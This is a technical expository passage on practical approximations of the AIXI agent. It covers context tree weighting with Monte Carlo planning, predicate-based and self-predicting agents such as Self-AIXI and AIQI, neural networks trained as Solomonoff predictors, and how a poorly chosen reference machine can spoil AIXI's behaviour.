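With $D=1$ and the record 0 1 0 1 0, where the first 0 serves only as context, there are two trees. One ignores the context and counts two ones and two zeros, so it gives the four bits a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/128. The other keeps separate counts for bits after a 0 and bits after a 1. Both bits after a 0 are 1, which has a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, and both bits after a 1 are 0, which also has a probability of 3/8. This tree therefore gives the four bits a probability of 9/64, six times as much as the first. The root value is ½ × 3/128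 + ½ × 9/64 = 21/256, and 6/7 of it comes from the tree that uses the context. That tree gives the next bit a 5/6 probability of being 1 and the other gives it 1/2, so the forecast is 6/7 × 5/6 + 1/7 × 1/2 = 11/14, or 79 per cent.

With $D=2$, each of the two lower nodes is itself an average. Let $K$, $K_0$ and $K_1$ be the counting probabilities at the root and at the nodes for a last bit of 0 and 1, and let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be the products of the two leaves below each of those nodes. The recursion gives

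$$\tfrac12K+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12K_0+\tfrac12S_0\right)\left(\tfrac12K_1+\tfrac12S_1\right)$$

Multiplying this out gives $K$ with weight 1/2 and the four products $K_0K_1$, $K_0S_1$, $S_0K_1$ and $S_0S_1$ with weight 1/8 each, which are the five trees with the right weights. One multiplication replaces four, and the same saving occurs at every level. A new bit changes the counts only on the path that matches the recent history, so the computer gets the exact average by updating just $D+1$ nodes.

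Veness and colleagues adapted context tree weighting for an agent in two ways. The trees use action bits as context but do not predict them, because the agent chooses its actions. Each percept bit also has its own tree, so reward bits do not share counts with observation bits. Tic-tac-toe, whose percepts take 21 bits, needs 21 trees. The time per cycle does not increase as the history gets longer, so the agent can run for millions of cycles.

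### Planning by sampling

Although this model takes little compute, exhaustive planning would still be infeasible. Tic-tac-toe has nine actions and an encoding with 19,683 possible observations, so there are about 10<sup>47</sup> sequences of actions and observations over nine cycles, before counting rewards. MC-AIXI-CTW instead uses ρUCT, a version of the Monte Carlo tree search that made computer Go programs much stronger. One simulation works as follows.

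1. Start from the current history and pick an action with a rule that balances promising actions against neglected ones.
2. Draw a percept at random from the mixture's forecast, add it to the imagined history, and update the context trees as if it had really occurred.
3. Repeat both steps until the imagined history is one that the search has not visited before, and add it to the search tree.
4. Choose random actions from there until the simulation is $m$ cycles long.
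5. Add up the rewards, update the average reward and the visit count of every history on the path, and reverse the changes to the context trees.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average. The rule in step 1 picks the action $a$ with the largest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward found so far after taking $a$ in history $h$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the smallest and largest possible rewards, and $T$ counts visits. The constant $C$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a history. Of these, 80 went left, with a scaled average of 0.5, and 20 went right, with a scaled average of 0.4. With $C=\sqrt2$, left scores 0.84 and right scores 1.08, so the next simulation goes right. If right keeps doing worse, its score falls and the search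 goes left again.

Because of step 2, the imagined agent learns from imagined percepts, so the approximation still values information as AIXI does. Doing well in the game Tiger depends on this. A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The reward is −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for finding the gold and −1 for listening, which identifies the tiger's door with 85 per cent accuracy. Opening a door at once has an expected reward of −45. Opening the door that seems safe has an expected reward of −6.5 after listening once, and about 6.7 after hearing the tiger on the same side twice. To score above zero, an agent has to take into account that listening now will change what it does later.

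With more simulations, the averages converge to the exact values for the given model and horizon, and the probability of choosing a worse action goes to zero.

### What the agent learned

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small games and then on a version of Pac-Man. In the mazes, several positions can look the same to the agent, and in two of the mazes all positions look the same. Extended Tiger adds a chair, and the agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and open a door only while standing. Kuhn poker uses three cards and one bet, and the opponent plays an optimal strategy. The tic-tac-toe opponent moves at random. The agent first learned while taking some random actions, and the researchers then measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles without exploration. The table lists what the agent needed to come close to the best possible score. The last column is for a simpler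 planner used in place of ρUCT, which compares only the first action and picks all later ones at random.

| Game | Cycles of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Average reward | With the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 4 maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
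| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Some of the optimal scores are easy to check. The best possible average in Kuhn poker is 1/18, or 0.056, which rounds to the agent's score. In tic-tac-toe a win is worth 2 and takes at least three moves, so no player can average more than 0.67 per move. The rock-paper-scissors opponent plays at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with rock. The best strategy is to play scissors in the random rounds, which breaks even on average but loses to rock a third of the time, and then to play paper against the repeated rock. This earns 1 in a quarter of all rounds, or 0.25 per round. The agent found this strategy, while the simpler planner reached only 0.20.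 In Extended Tiger the simpler planner scored about as much as an agent that only listens, because a plan to listen, stand up and open a door is rewarded only if the later actions are right.

The competitors were U-Tree, which Andrew McCallum introduced in 1996, and Active-LZ, from 2010. U-Tree splits a group of histories when a statistical test shows that their future rewards differ. Active-LZ builds its contexts much as Lempel-Ziv data compression does. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both in every game. Active-LZ learned much more slowly, and it has no result for tic-tac-toe because it would have to go through every possible percept in each cycle. U-Tree did well in most games, but its tests were so slow that the researchers set aside two days for 50,000 cycles.

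The comparison has some weaknesses. No public version of U-Tree existed, so Veness and colleagues wrote and tuned their own. They also set the context depth, planning horizon and exploration schedule of MC-AIXI-CTW separately for each game. Five million cycles is a lot of experience for a game with three cards.

The Pac-Man test was much larger, with about 10<sup>60</sup> possible states. The agent received 16 bits about adjacent walls, ghosts and food in its line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill was active, but no map. Its score rose with experience over 250,000 cycles, and also with the number of simulations. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. Nobody knows the optimal score for this game,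 so the result shows steady improvement but not how far the agent was from optimal play.

### What the restriction gives up

*Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), an earlier paper on the same approach, claims that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved", which is hard to accept for an agent whose memory is a fixed-length window. One cycle of Pac-Man takes 26 bits, so a 96-bit context covers fewer than four cycles. In tic-tac-toe, the 64-bit context covers fewer than three, which is enough only because each observation shows the whole board.

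If an environment shows the agent a number in cycle 1 and rewards it for repeating the number in cycle 100, AIXI gives that environment a high weight because a very short program describes it. An agent with a 96-bit context cannot see back 99 cycles, so it can only guess. Similarly, Solomonoff's method learns to predict the binary digits of π, but the last 96 digits give a counting method almost no useful information, so its predictions would stay close to even odds.

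Raising $D$ lengthens the window and adds little computing time, but the agent still needs enough experience to learn from the longer contexts. Each context has its own counts, so the agent learns about a context only when it recurs. Veness and colleagues write that the agent would need prohibitive amounts of experience wherever accurate prediction takes a large tree, and that expecting it to cope with real images or sound would be unrealistic.

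The short planning horizon causes a separate loss. Information can take several cycles to become useful, as in the toy decision with the light. MC-AIXI-CTW looked 2 to 12 cycles ahead, depending on the game, so it ignored any information that would become useful later than that. The researchers therefore had to add random exploration, which AIXI's equation does not need.

### Which guarantees survive

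Veness and colleagues prove results for stationary $n$-Markov environments, where the probabilities of the next percept depend only on the last $n$ cycles and the current action, and this dependence never changes. If the context is long enough to cover those cycles, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities. The total squared error grows at most with the logarithm of the number of cycles, so the average error per cycle goes to zero. AIXI's guarantee is stronger because its total error never exceeds $K(\mu)\ln 2$ in any computable environment $\mu$. The trees cannot match this because they estimate a probability at every leaf and keep making small corrections to the estimates.

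The same assumptions are enough for estimates of future reward to converge, for any fixed policy and horizon. A guarantee about the reward itself also requires that no mistake be permanent, which rules out a box that locks on the first button pressed. Under this condition, an agent that plans to the end of its life earns an average reward that approaches the best possible as its life gets longer. The proof covers countable lists of environments, but trees with adjustable probabilities form an uncountable set, so "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" concedes that the argument for its own agent "isn't completely rigorous". The program tested also had a short horizon and a limited number of simulations, which the theorem does not allow for.

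An agent that planned exactly with the tree mixture would have the highest expected reward averaged over the trees, for the same reason that AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter score, but this average would leave out nearly every computable environment.

### Gridworlds with hand-built models

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter tested how much the choice of model class matters. They published an open-source framework, AIXIjs, and used it to run a Bayesian agent with ρUCT planning in mazes of 10 × 10 tiles. The agent senses only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. It loses 1 point for each step onto an empty tile and 10 for hitting a wall, and one hidden tile gives it 100 points with a probability of 0.75 in every cycle it spends there. Listing every possible maze was impractical, because even a 6 × 6 maze with only two kinds of tile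 has 2<sup>36</sup>, or about 70 billion, layouts.

Aslanides and colleagues therefore built two model classes by hand. In the first, the agent knows the maze's layout and is uncertain only about which of the 100 tiles gives reward. In the second, it has a separate belief about each tile and must also discover the walls. Over 50 runs, the agent with the second class received significantly more reward. It had more to learn, so it explored more of the maze and was less likely to settle for a poor spot. With either class, the agent had almost stopped exploring after about 150 cycles.

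Planning was again a bottleneck. The agent used 600 samples and a horizon of 6, with a discount factor of 0.99, so the cycles it considered carried only 6 per cent of the total weight. Aslanides and colleagues point out that ρUCT wastes much of its search because it has no information about the maze's structure and keeps examining plans that go in circles. They also found that the agent did worse when the rewarding tile always gave a reward than when it gave one three times out of four. When the reward is certain, each visit to an unrewarding tile rules out a hypothesis completely. Few hypotheses then remain, and a short search often misses them.

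They compared this agent with one that uses Thompson sampling, which draws a single hypothesis at random according to the current beliefs and acts on it for a while. In theory, Thompson sampling does better in the very long run, but it earned less in these mazes. It often picked a hypothesis that put the reward more than six steps away, beyond the planner's horizon. When both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and a horizon of 10, the gap narrowed, because planning with one hypothesis takes less computation than planning with a hundred.

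### Yes-or-no questions about the whole history

The recursion for context trees still works if each branch depends on a yes-or-no question about the history instead of a recent bit, an extension Veness and colleagues had already suggested. Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) built such an agent in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*. Its questions, called predicates, can refer to anything in the record, such as whether the infection rate in part of a population has risen. With $D$ predicates, the method averages over about $2^{2^D}$ trees but updates only on the order of $D$ nodes. A predicate could test whether a particular number appeared in cycle 1, so the agent is no longer limited to a fixed window, but the right predicates still have to be found.

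Yang-Zhao and colleagues wrote a procedure that selects predicates from a long list. It repeatedly draws a few at random, checks which ones help identify situations where a particular reward is likely, and keeps those that pass often enough. On four small problems, the agent did at least as well as U-Tree and a similar method called PARSS-DT.

The main test was an epidemic on a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 connections, taken from real e-mail data. Each person is susceptible, exposed, infectious or recovered. These states alone allow about 10<sup>682</sup> combinations, and the agent sees only some test results. In each step it can do nothing, quarantine some share of the best-connected people for one step, or vaccinate a fifth of the population. Infections and interventions both reduce the reward, and ending the epidemic earns a bonus. The researchers generated 1,489 candidate predicates,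 for instance about infection rates in different groups and how often the agent had recently taken each action.

U-Tree and PARSS-DT did not improve at all on this problem, while the new agent learned sensible strategies. When one dose of vaccine only halved the risk of infection, it quarantined almost constantly and ended the epidemic quickly. When one dose cut the risk to a tenth, it mostly vaccinated and quarantined at selected moments. It also kept vaccinating people who had already had two doses, although further doses had no effect, a fact it could not have learned from any predicate on its list. Yang-Zhao and colleagues write that it did not learn optimal behaviour, except possibly with the weak vaccine. The agent learned nothing useful when random forests, a standard method, selected its predicates, so the result depends heavily on the selection step.

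### New predicates during learning

The 2022 agent chose its predicates once, at the start, and could not recover from a bad choice. In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023) let a human expert add new predicates while the agent runs. Their agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, keeps several models at once, each a mixture of trees over its own predicates. It weights the models by how well they have predicted rewards. When a new model arrives, it can drop the worst one.

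A new model has no record of predictions, so the agent sets its starting weight as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the whole mixture did. Suppose the mixture gave the past rewards a total probability of one in a thousand, and the discarded model gave them one in a million. The new model starts with a weight of one in a thousand. If it started with the discarded model's weight, that weight would be a thousand times lower, and the new model would take much longer to gain influence.

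In the experiments, a program took the place of a human expert and supplied a new model every 4,000 steps. The share of useful predicates started at 5 per cent and rose by 5 points with each model. The agent far outperformed U-Tree and PARSS-DT on the epidemic and on a taxi problem with a 2 × 5 grid, smaller than the usual 5 × 5. It also learned faster than a version in which new models inherited the old weight. On biased rock-paper-scissors, the agent eventually reached the optimum but was less stable than U-Tree, which needed to find only two predicates. The results are averages over five runs.

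The agent's estimates of future reward are also guaranteed to converge to those of the best sequence of models it has received, provided that the sequence does not change too often and that the models describe the environment. If none of them does, the guarantee does not apply. Yang-Zhao and colleagues name the "transfer of a huge burden of learning to the human expert" as a key limitation. Hutter thought that picking AIXItl's program by hand would be cheating, and choosing predicates by hand raises a similar concern, because some of the agent's success is then due to the person who chose them.

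### The scale reached so far

The 2023 paper calls DynamicHedgeAIXI the richest direct approximation of AIXI known at the time. Its largest test problem, the epidemic network, had 11 possible actions and involved learning over tens of thousands of steps. All the agents in this line received short codes or test results as input, never images or free text. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), a paper on agents that are smaller than their environments, calls practical approximations of AIXI a key area of interest, but the only work it cites for them is the 2011 one by Veness and colleagues.

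## Trained predictors as approximations to AIXI

MC-AIXI-CTW and its successors choose among hypotheses that people designed, such as trees over recent bits or lists of predicates. Another approach is to train a large neural network to predict, so that it learns its hypotheses during training. Developers already build language models this way, training a network on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) explores the hypothesis that Transformers, the networks behind language models, approximate Solomonoff's method better than any other existing predictor. A paper from Google DeepMind gives this idea a mathematical basis.

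### Training on the output of random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) start from the coin-toss interpretation of Solomonoff's weights. Under this interpretation, running random programs produces samples from Solomonoff's prior, even though no program can calculate the prior's probabilities exactly.

The network receives only the programs' outputs and forecasts each symbol from the ones before it. Training adjusts the network to lower its log-loss, which is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits when the forecast gave the actual symbol probability $p$. In the toy case with programs A, B and C, random input produces A eight times in 8,192 runs on average, B twice and C once, so nine in eleven outputs that start with 0101 continue with 0. If the network always gives 0 a probability of 50 per cent here, its average loss is 1 bit, and at 99 per cent it is 1.22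 bits. The lowest possible average loss, 0.68 bits, comes from giving 0 a probability of 9/11, which is Solomonoff's forecast and which the network can learn from the outputs alone.

Grau-Moya and colleagues limit the length of the programs, their running time and the length of their output, because there are infinitely many programs, some run forever without printing, and outputs can be infinitely long. They prove that the frequencies in the data converge to Solomonoff's probabilities as the number of samples and all three limits grow. A network that matches these frequencies then converges to Solomonoff's predictor. This last step assumes that the network can represent the frequencies and that training finds them, assumptions they call "unrealistic".

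They also prove that the programs need not come from fair coin tosses. Almost any computable distribution works if it gives every finite program a positive probability, because it is equivalent to coin tosses on some other universal machine. Choosing the training data is therefore a way of choosing the reference machine. In their programming language, a non-uniform distribution increased the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137.

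### What the networks learned

Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes, on sequences of up to 256 symbols. Each network saw 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences. The largest Transformer had six layers, far fewer than a typical language model.

One source of data was random prediction trees up to 24 bits deep, for which context tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian forecast, so the best possible result is known. The largest Transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time, came close. This is good evidence that a network can learn to average over many hypotheses, though only for a class in which a short algorithm already does so without training. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs did best.

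The networks also learned 15 tasks at once, including arithmetic and reversing strings. The largest Transformer did best by a clear margin, but the Transformers again did poorly on longer sequences.

For the main experiment, the researchers ran random programs in a language with seven instructions, for up to 1,000 steps and with 200 memory cells. Solomonoff's forecasts can't be computed, so the researchers compared the networks with an upper limit on his log-loss, which is at most $k$ bits for a sequence that a $k$-bit program prints. They calculated this limit from a shortened version of the program that had generated each sequence. All the networks had a loss below this limit, and larger ones generally did better. This does not show that the networks came close to Solomonoff's method, whose loss may be far below the limit because many other programs can print the same sequence.

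Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the networks trained on random programs on the other two sources. The Transformers gained a little accuracy on the 15 tasks, and the LSTMs improved most over uniform guessing on the tree data. The researchers conclude that the program data contain enough transferable patterns for these tasks, but they say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal in the way Solomonoff's method is.

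### Predictors that are nearly right

Log-loss is also the length of the data after compression with the predictor's forecasts, so training for low loss is training for compression. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), a review by five members of the same group, develops this view. According to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026), the review identifies extending the theory to networks that only approximately minimize the loss as an important open problem.

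Li and Teng take a first step. Let $\eta$ be the extra log-loss of a trained predictor, in bits, compared with the perfect mixture and added up over the whole sequence. For a source with prior weight $w$, the perfect mixture has the usual Bayesian limit on its total error, of order $\log(1/w)$. For the trained predictor, the guaranteed limit on the total squared error is of order

$$\log\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}$$

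and they prove that the second term is unavoidable in the worst case.

The proof alters the predictor only in situations that rarely arise. Suppose the mixture gives the beginning of some sequence a probability of one in a million, and the altered predictor then gives each of the next 10,000 bits a probability of one half. Each of these forecasts adds at most one bit of loss, and they occur in at most one in a million samples, so the total extra loss is at most 0.01 bits. On that one sequence, however, each forecast has a squared error of 1/2, for a total of 5,000. The exact mixture has a total error of at most 14 if the source's own weight is also about one in a million.

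The extra error, averaged over all sources by their training weights, is only of order $\eta$. If a new set of tasks gives no source more than $C$ times its training weight, the limit on this error is of order $\log C+C\eta$. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks and badly on rare tasks, and why developers should add synthetic data for important tasks that are rare in the training set. They did not test the explanation on a language model. The assumption about $\eta$ is demanding, because an extra loss of 0.001 bits per symbol adds up to 10 bits over 10,000 symbols and grows without bound over an infinite sequence.

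The average is less reassuring for an agent than for a forecaster, because the agent's actions help determine which histories occur and may lead to ones that were rare in training.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

Even a perfect predictor leaves AIXI with its exhaustive planning. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent that replaces most of this planning with prediction. It keeps AIXI's mixture over environments, $\xi$, and adds a mixture over policies, $\zeta$ (the Greek letter zeta), which serves as a model of itself. Policies gain weight in $\zeta$ when they predict the agent's actual actions well. In history $h$ the agent chooses

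$$\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected future reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and afterwards acts as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI instead assumes that every later action will be the best one. Self-AIXI therefore has one maximum, over the current action, and averages over everything after it. Hutter had already suggested in 2003 that one could treat the agent's own actions as universally distributed. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* compares Self-AIXI to human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

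The agent can improve because it may choose a better action than its self-model predicted. The self-model learns from this choice, and later estimates then assume better behaviour. But the agent can also get stuck. Suppose the discount factor in the two-button box is 0.9 and the self-model predicts left in every later cycle, whatever happens. Pressing left is then worth 0.5. Pressing right gives no reward now and 0.5 in each later cycle, which is worth 0.45. The agent therefore presses left for ever, although always pressing right is worth 0.9. If it once pressed right by accident, the right button would give a reward of 1 from then on, a further press would be worth at least 0.55, and the agent would keep pressing it. Because it never presses right, it never finds out that its self-model is wrong about what it would do afterwards.

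Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to optimal planning, but their proof needed an extra assumption about such unvisited situations. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, call this assumption unjustified. They add a small probability of random actions in every cycle and prove that the agent eventually comes within a small margin of the best achievable value. Self-AIXI's own policy must also be among the policies in $\zeta$, another case of the grain of truth condition. Meulemans and colleagues note that reflective oracles, or their own inductor, can meet this condition.

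### An agent that predicts its own rewards

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), also drops the model of the environment. It predicts how much reward will follow each possible action and takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

| Agent | Predicts | Value of an action |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | percepts | expected reward if all later actions are the best ones |
| Self-AIXI | percepts and its own actions | expected reward if later actions follow its self-model |
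| AIQI | its own future reward | the prediction itself |

AIQI predicts the return, the discounted reward over the next $H$ cycles, rounded down to one of $M$ levels. In the two-button box with a discount factor of 0.9 and $H=3$, pressing right three times gives rewards of 0, 1 and 1, for a return of 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.171. Pressing left three times gives a return of 0.1355. With ten levels both round down to 0.1, so the agent can't tell them apart, while with a hundred levels they become 0.17 and 0.13.

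The agent learns from returns that it has already received, but the return of a cycle is complete only after another $H-1$ cycles. AIQI therefore writes a return into its record only once every $N$ cycles, where $N$ is at least $H$, and keeps $N$ such records, each starting in a different cycle. In every cycle it uses the record whose next return is due. A Bayesian mixture $\psi$ of return-predictors then gives a probability to each possible return $z$, and the estimated value of action $a$ is

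$$\hat Q(h,a)=\sum_z z\,\psi(z\mid h,a)$$

With probability $1-\tau$ the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and with probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.

Kim and Lee prove that for any margin $\varepsilon$ there are settings with which AIQI is *strong asymptotically ε-optimal*. This means that in every environment of a given class, with probability 1, the gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value shrinks in the long run to at most $\varepsilon$. The same holds for its value in the mixture of these environments, where AIXI is optimal by definition. For a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, the theorem works with these settings:

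| Setting | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $H$ | cycles counted in a return | 66 |
| $M$ | levels of rounding | at least 1,000 |
| $N$ | cycles between recorded returns | at least 104 |
| $\tau$ | share of random actions | at most 0.001 |

Each of the 104 records thus gains one return every 104 cycles. The theorem gives no time by which the agent will perform well. With two actions, its proof applies only after the forecasts' remaining error has fallen below about 10<sup>−129</sup>. The agent may perform well much earlier, but the theorem does not prove this.

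The main assumption is again a grain of truth. The mixture must contain a predictor that gives the true probabilities of AIQI's own returns, which depend on how AIQI acts, and so on the mixture itself. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, so their general solution is incomputable. They also assume that later rewards lose weight at least as fast as under a constant discount factor. AIQI has no explicit model of the environment, but predicting returns well still requires modelling. In chess, for example, a good predictor must somehow work out who is winning.

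AIQI's guarantee covers only experience it has produced itself. Kim and Lee describe a game made of short episodes in which taking action 1 at every step earns 1, starting with action 1 and then deviating earns nothing, and starting with any other action earns a sure reward of, say, 0.3. If AIQI learns from the record of a player who starts with action 1 but finishes the sequence only 15 per cent of the time, it learns that starting with action 1 is worth 0.15 and avoids it, although an agent with a correct model of the game would earn 1 in every episode. This matters for networks that learn from records of human behaviour, as language models do.

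Kim and Lee also compared a computable version, which predicts returns with context trees, with MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. Given the same computing time, their program earned more reward in all three games over eight runs. It needs no simulations, while MC-AIXI-CTW had only 40 to 200 per move, fewer than in the original tests of these games. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW reaches the optimum when given far more computation. Their theorem does not cover the tested program, because they set $N$ equal to $H$, which leaves out the extra cycles that the proof needs.

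### The case for scaling prediction

In June 2026 Google DeepMind posted *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long report, since revised, on how AI might develop beyond human level. Hutter and Legg, who have an obvious interest in the theory, are co-authors. The report combines the two lines of work by arguing that if a network trained on enough varied data approaches universal prediction, and agents such as Self-AIXI and AIQI can rely mostly on a predictor, then training ever larger predictors and adding some planning might lead to very general intelligence. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues write that these arguments lend "some support" to the conjecture that current methods can go quite far, but are "neither complete nor conclusive".

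The same report gives the main reasons for doubt. Genewein and colleagues say that deriving practical algorithms that scale "remains elusive", and compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a modern engine. They add that this theory is arguably not the main driver of modern AI, and that current models are weak at continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

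Some steps of the argument rest on proofs and others on experiments or analogies:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| The lowest log-loss belongs to the Bayesian mixture over the sources of the training data | Proved |
| With random programs as the sources and no limits, this mixture is Solomonoff's | Proved |
| Training finds the mixture | Assumed in the proofs; measured with small networks on tree data |
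| A predictor that comes close is nearly as good | Proved on average; false for some rare sources |
| Good predictions of returns lead to nearly optimal actions | Proved in the limit, given a grain of truth and random exploration |
| Text from the internet can replace random programs | Analogy |
| The planning software around a language model does the work of AIXI's planner | Open question, according to Genewein and colleagues |

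Language models appear only in the last two rows. Internet text is a sample of what people have written, and nobody has shown that it gives positive weight to every computable source. The success of language models is consistent with the theory, but also with the narrower explanation that they learn the regularities of human text and little else.

Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning method, so it should be compared with an untrained network together with its training procedure. A language model already trained on a large part of the internet should be compared with an AIXI that has been given the same text.

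### What the recipe needs from data and computation

The short training recipe consists of a network design, a rule for adjusting the weights and a source of data. Most of the information in the trained network comes from the data, but the data can themselves come from a short program. If a pseudo-random generator with a fixed starting number produces the random programs, the code for the generator and the training completely describes the trained network, even if the network has billions of weights. If this code takes a million bits (125 kilobytes), then by Legg's theorem there is a sequence, with a program only slightly longer than a million bits, that the network predicts wrongly at every step, however long the training lasted.

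Truly random data do not help much either. If a short piece of code builds a predictor from given information and random bits, then with high probability the predictor does not do much better than universal induction that starts from the same information (*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, 2026). To beat universal induction that starts from nothing, a developer therefore has to supply information about the world. Human text contains a lot of it, and Grau-Moya and colleagues say this gives language models an advantage over their own networks, since random programs rarely resemble human tasks. Genewein and colleagues mention text collections of three trillion tokens (words or parts of words), but cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade.

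The network also has to store what it learns. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, found that large pre-trained models compress data very well, but worse than standard compression programs once the size of the model counts as part of the compressed file. They then trained smaller Transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images and audio. Even small models compressed several kinds of data well, but the paper reports that, unlike large models, they generally transferred poorly to kinds they had not been trained on. A universal predictor would learn a new kind from the data itself.

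Limited computation means the training data can cover only part of Solomonoff's mixture. If coin tosses choose the programs, a particular 40-bit program has about a one in 17,000 chance of appearing in 64 million samples. In a language with seven instructions, such a program is about 14 instructions long. To predict what longer programs print, the network has to generalise from the short ones it has seen, and the convergence proof does not show how it could do so.

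The network's own running time can also limit the approximation. Programs in the experiments could run for 1,000 steps, while the largest Transformer had six layers. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that simulating such programs step by step would require a network as deep as the number of steps and wide enough to run many programs in parallel, though networks can sometimes find shortcuts. Letting a model write out intermediate steps also gives it more computation.

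Genewein and colleagues warn against relying on computation alone, because brute-force search fails in almost every domain beyond toy problems, including chess, even with more computing power. The gains have come from better starting assumptions, rules of thumb and learned estimates that make the search smaller. They estimate that training efficiency improves by about a factor of three each year, largely through the accumulation of many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

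## How a bad choice of reference machine ruins AIXI

Even with unlimited computing time, AIXI depends on its reference machine, which sets the weights of its hypotheses. Any universal machine can run another's programs by adding a fixed number of extra bits to each. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that these extra bits, though harmless for prediction, can permanently spoil an agent's behaviour.

### Evidence about actions not taken

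Suppose a badly chosen reference machine gives a false hypothesis ten times the weight of the true one. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guesses, so if the two hypotheses forecast different bits, the next bit rules out the false one after perhaps one mistake. The false hypothesis does no harm if the forecasts never differ. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), concludes that Solomonoff's method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible reference machine.

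Now suppose the two hypotheses concern the two-button box, with a discount factor of 0.9. Under the false hypothesis, the left button works as it really does, but one press of the right button breaks the box, which then never gives any reward. Pressing left for ever is worth 0.5 under both hypotheses. Pressing right for ever is worth 0.9 in the true box and 0 in the breakable one, so its expected value is 0.9/11, or about 0.08. The agent therefore presses left. Both hypotheses predict the reward of 0.5, so their weights stay at ten to one however many times it does so. Two presses of the right button would eliminate the false hypothesis, but the agent never presses it.

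Leike and Hutter note that AIXI, too, learns to predict the value of its own actions correctly, but generally not the value of actions it does not take.

### A machine that scrambles the actions

The simpler of their two constructions, the indifference prior, applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles. Let there be two actions, 0 and 1. Every program on the new machine $U'$ starts with $m$ extra bits $s$, one for each cycle, followed by an ordinary program $p$ for the old machine $U$. Wherever the extra bit is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before $p$ reads it:

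$$U'(sp,\;a_1..a_m)=U(p,\;a_1..a_m\oplus s)$$

The symbol ⊕ stands for this swapping. Actions after cycle $m$ reach the program unchanged.

Suppose the agent lives for one cycle, and an ordinary 3-bit program gives a reward of 1 for pressing left and 0 for pressing right. On the new machine, it becomes two 4-bit programs, each with a weight of 1/16. One rewards left and the other, with the buttons swapped, rewards right, so the pair adds 1/16 to the value of each button. The same happens to every other ordinary program, so the two buttons have equal value.

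A longer life doesn't help, because every cycle has its own extra bit and all combinations of extra bits have the same weight. If the agent presses left in the first cycle and receives a reward, it may work out that the first bit was 0, but it learns nothing about the second. All actions tie in every cycle, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. If it takes the first action in alphabetical order, as Hutter suggests, it would press left throughout its life, whatever the buttons did. The same construction works for more than two actions if the machine arranges them in a circle and shifts each choice by a secret number of places.

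The machine is still universal. A program that starts with $m$ zeros leaves every action unchanged, so every computable environment keeps a positive weight and no description grows by more than $m$ bits. Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer. The machine also has to match the agent's lifetime, because an agent that lives beyond cycle $m$ can affect its later rewards normally.

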